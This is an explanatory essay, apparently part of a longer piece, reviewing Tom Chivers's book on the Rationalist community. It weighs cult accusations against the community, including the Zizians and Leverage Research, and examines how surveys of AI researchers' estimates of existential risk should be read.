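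Cults are bad, roughly, because they cut members off from friends and family, give a leader control over their lives, exploit them and punish them for leaving. Neither polyamory nor asking for donations involves any of this by itself, and some of the movement's money came from very rich outsiders. In *Crying Through the Walls*, David Morris, a historian of technology who is hostile to the movement, names the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among its funders.

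This is a good defence against the charge that Rationalists are wicked, but Cegłowski made the comparison because he thought people in cults are usually mistaken. His argument depends on cult members holding their beliefs whether or not those are true, which could also happen in a friendly group without a dictator. One test is whether members can disagree and stay. Elton thought the strongest criticism in Chivers's book came from Robin Hanson, an economist who is a central figure in the community and had debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky. Hanson said that Rationalists had so much hubris that they tried to reinvent everything, from online forums to relationships. Tom H., a less friendly reviewer, considered the sex cult charge a red herring. He wished Chivers had asked why so many of the community's rational conclusions match what its members already preferred, which is a better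 reason for suspicion than their love lives.

The next chapter is called "You can't psychoanalyse your way to the truth". Leech mentions one attempt to do so that Chivers discusses, in which the journalist Dylan Matthews suggested that of course people in Silicon Valley think good software will save the world. They may find the thought flattering, but flattering beliefs are sometimes true, and anyone can explain away the other side like this. Sceptics, for example, may find it comforting to think that their children will have ordinary lives. A suspicious motive is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

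### How much the robes should count

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two views combine. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims that something will destroy humanity are true, so a claim picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being true. Suppose also that cult-like signs surround 20 per cent of the true claims and 60 per cent of the false ones. Then 20 true claims and 540 false ones have such signs, and a claim with these signs has a 20 in 560 chance of being true, or about 3.6 per cent.

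Now suppose that someone looks into the arguments and finds support of a kind that exists for half of true claims but only one in twenty false ones. It is ten times as likely if the claim is true. Of the 20 true claims 10 have this support, and of the 540 false ones 27 do. The chance is now 10 in 37, or about 27 per cent. In terms of odds, the calculation is

1:9 × ⅓ × 10 = 10:27.

Someone who saw the robes and shut the door would have put the probability at 3.6 per cent, while someone who looked only at the arguments would have put it at 53 per cent, or odds of 10 to 9. Each would have ignored useful evidence. Alexander's learned helplessness amounts to replacing the factor of ten for the arguments with a one, on the ground that false claims come with equally convincing arguments, which leaves the answer at 3.6 per cent. That is reasonable for someone who has only eloquence to go on, but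 the results of experiments on AI systems do not depend on how well a believer argues.

The factor of three is open to dispute as well. Even a true claim, if it sounds mad, will attract people who don't mind looking mad. Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, describes Jack Parsons, who began experimenting with rockets in the California desert in the late 1930s, when the scientific and military establishment did not believe that anyone could send a rocket into space. Parsons also belonged to a polyamorous, devil-worshipping cult. He went on to co-found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, now part of NASA. A single case, remembered because Parsons was right, can't establish how often the signs appear around true claims, but it does show that they can. Dividing by three again for each oddity would also be a mistake, because group houses, jargon and polyamory may all come from being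 young and living near San Francisco.

The signs become less informative once people outside the group share the worry. If only the visitors in robes believe in the UFO, life in their compound may explain why, but it cannot explain the belief of an astronomer who has never met them. By Leech's account, Chivers believed that 17 per cent of technical researchers expected AGI to have highly negative effects, which is far more people than live in a few group houses in Berkeley.

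Outsiders' support counts most, however, when they have made up their own minds, and Leslie names Altman and Elon Musk among those whom Rationalist ideas have influenced. He also reports that Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, told staff in 2023 that the company needed a bunker to protect its scientists from the technology they were building. A former colleague said that Sutskever expected "a rapture". Sutskever's expertise makes his fear harder to dismiss than a blogger's, but he was still susceptible to the kind of thinking that Cegłowski described.

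### The groups that did become cults

In 2019, the year Chivers's book appeared, former students of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clearer thinking, arrived for a reunion in California and found that police had closed the site. Five masked protesters in black robes were inside and had come to denounce the Rationalists, as Mojave describes in *The Zizians*. They were part of a loose group of vegan anarchists around a blogger known as Ziz, who had moved to the Bay Area to help save the world and had come to despise the mainstream community.

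In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, including the Zizians. Brennan, who is a Rationalist, interviewed ten people with ties to such groups, some of them friends or former partners. These connections made the interviews unusually frank but Brennan somewhat less detached.

The trouble at Leverage Research, a private institute, grew out of a theory of psychology. Researchers charted one another's goals and beliefs and held "debugging" sessions that could last six hours or more. When the theory proved incomplete, they turned to bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Eventually some groups had to work around people's beliefs about demons to decide who would fetch the groceries,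 and rival factions fought each other with occult rituals. Members lived together and relied on Leverage for work, friends, housing and therapy. Groups also kept their research secret from one another, so the saner ones could not restrain the rest.

Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, was more like the popular idea of a cult because it had a dominant leader, Brent Dill. He taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives. If a follower objected to something Dill did, Dill would ask several others about it and send whichever one took his side to talk to the objector. One former member thought Dill's cynicism did more lasting harm than the sexual violations or the pressure to take drugs.

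Brennan links the Zizians to six violent deaths. Leslie says that members of the group attacked their landlord over rent, that he shot one of them dead, and that he was stabbed to death in January 2025. A border agent and a Zizian died in a gunfight in Vermont, and the parents of another member were found shot in Pennsylvania. RealClearReligion's *Chatbots May Need a Cult Deprogrammer* (2026) reports that the 24-year-old AI researcher accused of killing the landlord has pleaded not guilty.

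Academics who study abusive groups often treat beliefs as an excuse for control that works through threats, isolation or lack of sleep. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their case the beliefs came first. The Zizians had argued for years for a version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, under which one should always escalate when threatened. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, which means acting on whatever follows from them, and who do not let convention stop them. Doing both is dangerous if the ideas are wrong. Alexander had warned in his essay that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for nearly everyone, nearly all the time.

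Brennan also blames the implied promise in Yudkowsky's early posts that readers could learn to think well enough to solve their own problems and help decide humanity's future. This attracted unhappy people who wanted an authority to perfect them. Many believed that AI would soon kill everyone and lacked the skills to do anything about it, so they attached themselves to whoever offered them a role. Cegłowski's complaint about grandiosity holds up well here. One interviewee said that the fear of AI supplied "a story in which they matter", and another said that talk of dead babies can justify "an awful lot".

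The same belief did other people no harm. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first Rationalist group house, and he got out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on it. The house helped him recover and learn programming, and he now works as a programmer and gives to charity. Brennan found that groups stayed healthy when they had outside goals they could visibly fail at, such as writing software, and went wrong when members spent their days in long, tense conversations about one another's minds. Brennan describes the wider community as "remarkably functional" and says Yudkowsky discourages isolation and spends time with people who disagree with him.

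The noncentral defence therefore fails for Black Lotus, the Zizians and Leverage's worst groups, because they had the features that make "cult" a damning word. Chivers's answer still fits most of the community, though the bad groups are less clearly separate from the rest than Brennan suggests. Morris notes that Leverage had the same billionaire funders as the wider movement. A Bloomberg report quoted in *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* drew on interviews with eight women at all levels of the community. It called sexual harassment and abuse there distressingly common and said that opportunists used the prospect of doom as an excuse. Eight interviews are enough to show that the problem reached beyond a few closed groups, but not to show how common it was.

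The critic Max Read goes further than Brennan, writing that the whole Rationalist programme "effectively generates potential cult subjects", in a passage Ingram quotes in *How did Rationalism lead to the creation of a murder cult?*. Testing that claim would require knowing whether Rationalists form such groups more often than other people do. Leech pointed out in 2019 that any large population contains enough bad people to make it look evil, and guessed that LessWrong had 100,000 visitors a month. Half a dozen bad groups would be few among 100,000 people, but a lot if the subculture has only a few thousand people at most, as Tom H. estimated. Nobody has a comparable figure for churches or start-ups. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that Rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about.

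None of these groups did harm because someone had miscalculated the risk from AI, and people can do terrible things because of a true belief. But the groups' history counts against the Rationalists' confidence that careful reasoning will keep them from disaster. Brennan also credits the community with being right early about the COVID-19 pandemic, and observes that its clearest successes have been about events in the outside world and its worst failures about human nature. A forecast about AI depends on both how machines will behave and how people will handle them. Brennan now advises Rationalists to believe a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it ends with something so important that nothing else matters. Cegłowski could have given the same advice in Zagreb, and it applies to the argument for AI risk as much as to the Zizians' beliefs.

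## The verdict Chivers reached

Chivers had felt the conflict that Brennan's advice is meant to resolve. He had followed a long chain of reasoning about AI to an alarming conclusion, and part of him still recoiled from it. Near the end of the book, he tried to find out why, with help from Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

### An argument with himself

Salamon's exercise adapts a method for two people who disagree, which Chivers explained to Greenberg with the example of school uniforms. If one person supports uniforms only because they think uniforms reduce bullying, evidence to the contrary would change their mind. Bullying is therefore a "crux", and the two can look into that instead of arguing about uniforms. In an internal double crux, one person argues for each of two conflicting beliefs in turn until they find the source of the conflict. Part of Chivers accepted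 the case for AI risk, and part of him was sceptical.

Speaking for the sceptical side, Chivers talked about his children. He could picture them living through climate change, with altered coastlines, worse storms and famines in countries he doesn't visit. His daughter might still be a doctor and his son a journalist. If the Rationalists were right about AI, the children might be killed to make way for paperclip factories, turned into software or kept as pets. He felt parents should be able to advise their children, and he had no advice for a future like that. As Salamon had instructed, he paused and then summed it up as "I'm scared for my children." He was crying, and he apologised for it. Salamon told him she cried at about half her workshops.

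Chivers decided that this fear was the "yuck" he had felt whenever he thought about the arguments. Fear of a conclusion isn't evidence against it, so he had one less reason to disbelieve the arguments. If the exercise had instead revealed a belief about computers, such as that software improves slowly, he could have checked it, and it might have lowered his estimate of the risk.

But he also had no new reason to believe. His own chapter title says that you can't psychoanalyse your way to the truth, and that applies to analysing yourself. People can reject an idea because it frightens them and still be right to reject it. Velikovsky's history was wrong even though Scott Alexander could not say what was wrong with it. Salamon was also not a neutral guide, since CFAR is part of the community whose beliefs Chivers was testing.

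His speech did contain the beginnings of an argument. He said it was as pointless for him to guess what a superintelligence would do as for a gorilla to wonder how humans would change the world. If he was right, confident predictions of extinction are as doubtful as confident predictions of a doctor and a journalist.

McCluskey, in his *Book review*, called the account of the internal double crux exercise really great, though he thought it covered perhaps 3 per cent of what CFAR teaches. He was puzzled that Chivers did not connect it with the book's seven chapters on biases, which end with a warning that knowing about biases can make people more biased. The exercise partly addresses that problem because it makes people question their own motives, whereas they can easily use a list of biases against opponents.

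### Fourteen per cent

Chivers took his final estimate from surveys of AI researchers. By Leech's account he began by thinking a catastrophe less than 1 per cent likely and ended at about 14 per cent:

0.80 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14.

The first number is used as the chance that AGI arrives within a century, and the second as the chance that it turns out very badly if it does. Multiplying two such probabilities would be correct, but Leech describes both numbers as shares of people: 80 per cent of technical researchers think AGI is 90 per cent likely within a century, and 17 per cent think its effects will be highly negative. Including the 90 per cent would lower the answer only to 12 per cent, but treating a share of people as a probability can cause a much larger error.

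Suppose 17 out of 100 researchers each put the chance of disaster at 60 per cent. The average is 11 per cent if the other 83 put it at 1 per cent, and 35 per cent if they put it at 30 per cent. In both cases, 17 per cent of the researchers expect a disaster. Leech may have compressed a more careful passage, but as he describes it, the 14 per cent is only a rough guide to what researchers believed.

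The date Chivers gave in the Irish Times has a similar problem. He wrote that researchers saw a 90 per cent chance of superintelligent AI by 2075. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey with the same odds and year, but its respondents were forecasting "high-level machine intelligence", which means roughly human-level ability. If this was his source, he left out the time it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

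The closest later counterpart is a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. One question was how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4 per cent for extinction within 100 years from a 2023 survey, almost exactly Chivers's figure.

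That match is less impressive than it looks. Half of the 1,321 researchers answered 5 per cent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent to bring the mean up to 16.2. Anyone who wants to defer to researchers has to choose between the median and the mean, which is three times as high. Individual estimates run from less than 0.01 per cent, from the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The average of those two estimates is about 50 per cent, which is far from what either of them believes.

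Averaging works well when many people make independent errors about something they can judge, such as the weight of an ox. AI researchers know how to build AI, but none of them has seen a superintelligence, and many have read the same arguments about it, while others barely know them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the argument, or perhaps people who find it silly don't bother to learn its vocabulary.

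The result also depends on who is asked and what they are asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes researchers' complaints about the framing of the questions in Grace's survey and about funding links with effective altruism. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the survey. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3 per cent prioritised existential risk. That doesn't contradict Grace's result, because someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about something more likely.

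In a newer survey on what to do about AI, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. People with almost any estimate of the risk could favour that.

Much also depends on what counts as a "highly negative" outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. "Highly negative" could mean anything from an event of that size to extinction.

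The exact figure matters less for deciding whether to worry. Inside an AI laboratory, a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but almost nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing. An UnHerd writer suspected in September 2025 that Yudkowsky and Soares were overconfident, yet considered a 25 per cent risk at least a thousand times too high to accept. That implies a limit of about one in 4,000. Only an estimate as low as LeCun's would fall below it. Chivers's 14 per cent is far above it, and so is the 1 per cent chance of an AI takeover given by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two self-described AI optimists.

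### What the reviewers objected to

Leech thought Chivers's big mistake was to defer to the surveys at all. He thought Chivers had heard enough from both sides to judge their arguments, which Leech did not find equally convincing, and he attributed Chivers's reluctance to an amateur's modesty. The criticism is fair in one respect, because a reader could calculate the 14 per cent without reading the chapters about paperclips and chess. But Chivers was a journalist with a philosophy degree and no training in AI, and Alexander advises people in that position to distrust their own sense of which argument is winning. Leech also conceded that moving from under 1 per cent to 14 was a large change, and that readers were lucky to have a journalist go so far.

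Leech also complained that Chivers interviewed weak critics, such as Brooks and the two who called the Rationalists a cult, when better ones existed. He had in mind the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argued that aligning an AI means solving ethics and decision theory at once. In a passage Leech quotes, Nostalgebraist pictures an "Alignment monastery" that carries on the work for centuries and may never succeed. This is a much better objection than Brooks's, because Nostalgebraist accepts that the problem is real and questions why anyone expects to solve it on a deadline. But it isn't reassuring about the risk if companies build AGI before that work is finished. Leech admitted that anonymous bloggers may not be the best subjects for a mass-market book.

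McCluskey complained that the book barely explains why other AIs could not stop a bad one. This matters to the verdict because, if AIs of similar strength can restrain one another, one that goes wrong might cause a disaster that people survive. But McCluskey also said that Chivers otherwise came very close to covering every claim a layman could follow.

McCluskey also doubted a remedy that Chivers attributes to Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism: treaties under which companies would submit AGI designs for outside scrutiny before switching them on. Such treaties might work for something like the first moon landing, which involved only a few launches. But McCluskey expected hundreds of attempts that looked promising, and perhaps millions of occasions when a developer switched on an AI with some hope that it would reach human level, too many for inspectors to keep up with.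 Barnett and his co-founders would find that number of attempts encouraging, since each is also a chance to learn.

Several readers found the book too kind. Tom H. called it "half science reporting, half fan letter" and suspected that Chivers had usually encountered criticisms of the Rationalists in their own writings, alongside their replies. Another Goodreads reviewer complained that Chivers would raise an objection, decide that both sides had good arguments and conclude that the problem probably deserved some resources anyway, an attitude that "feels quaint in 2022".

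Aaronson had predicted the charge of excessive sympathy in his *Book review*. He answered that Chivers constantly challenged the Rationalists with points that would be fatal to their worldview if they held up. He valued the book because almost no other outsider had judged the Rationalists' ideas by whether they were true, instead of by how quirky or offensive they were. Aaronson is hardly impartial, as Chivers counts him among the Rationalists and defends him in the book against feminist bloggers. Yet even he finished it without knowing whether AI would threaten civilisation in the next 500 years. Another reader, Jacob Aron, wrote that the book had only slightly shifted his view that AI risk was a very low priority.

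The Rationalists had feared that the book would be hostile. Chivers told Greenberg that Alexander's $1,000 bet began on the Reddit forum for Alexander's blog, where Chivers had introduced himself under his real name and invited questions. One user warned the others to stay away. Alexander replied that Chivers seemed reasonable and offered to let someone independent judge the book. A couple of years later the user conceded. The bet settled whether the book was hostile, but not whether it was critical enough.

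### Chivers after 2019

In the same January 2022 interview, Chivers still took the risk seriously but did not sound certain of it. He expected AGI in his own lifetime or his children's. He thought each step of the argument was hard to dispute, and that people dismissed it because the conclusion sounded like science fiction. He also allowed that AGI might prove harmless for some unforeseen reason, or that clever people might fix the problem. He thought this justified having some people work on it, even though people who follow strange arguments to their conclusions will often be wrong.

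By then Chivers was less of an outsider. He called himself "rationalist fond" and said the book had brought him friends among Rationalists and effective altruists. He and Greenberg also discussed "crony beliefs", the writer Kevin Simler's term for beliefs that people hold for their social rewards, much as a firm might employ the mayor's nephew. Chivers liked Simler's suggestion that Rationalists avoid the problem by rewarding one another for admitting mistakes, but wondered whether his own hope that this was true might be a crony belief. The same doubt applies to his later views on AI, which he had stronger social reasons to keep than when he started the book.

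In September 2026 Chivers was covering the subject as news for Semafor. In *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) that another researcher at the company then put the chance of that outcome at more than 10 per cent.

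The next day, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Chivers reported that leading figures in AI had backed the warning. One was Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's who, according to Axios, had just joined OpenAI's board. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His short timescale is new, but he had worried about AI for years, so his concern doesn't add support from outside the group. Chivers wrote both pieces as news and gave no updated estimate of his own.
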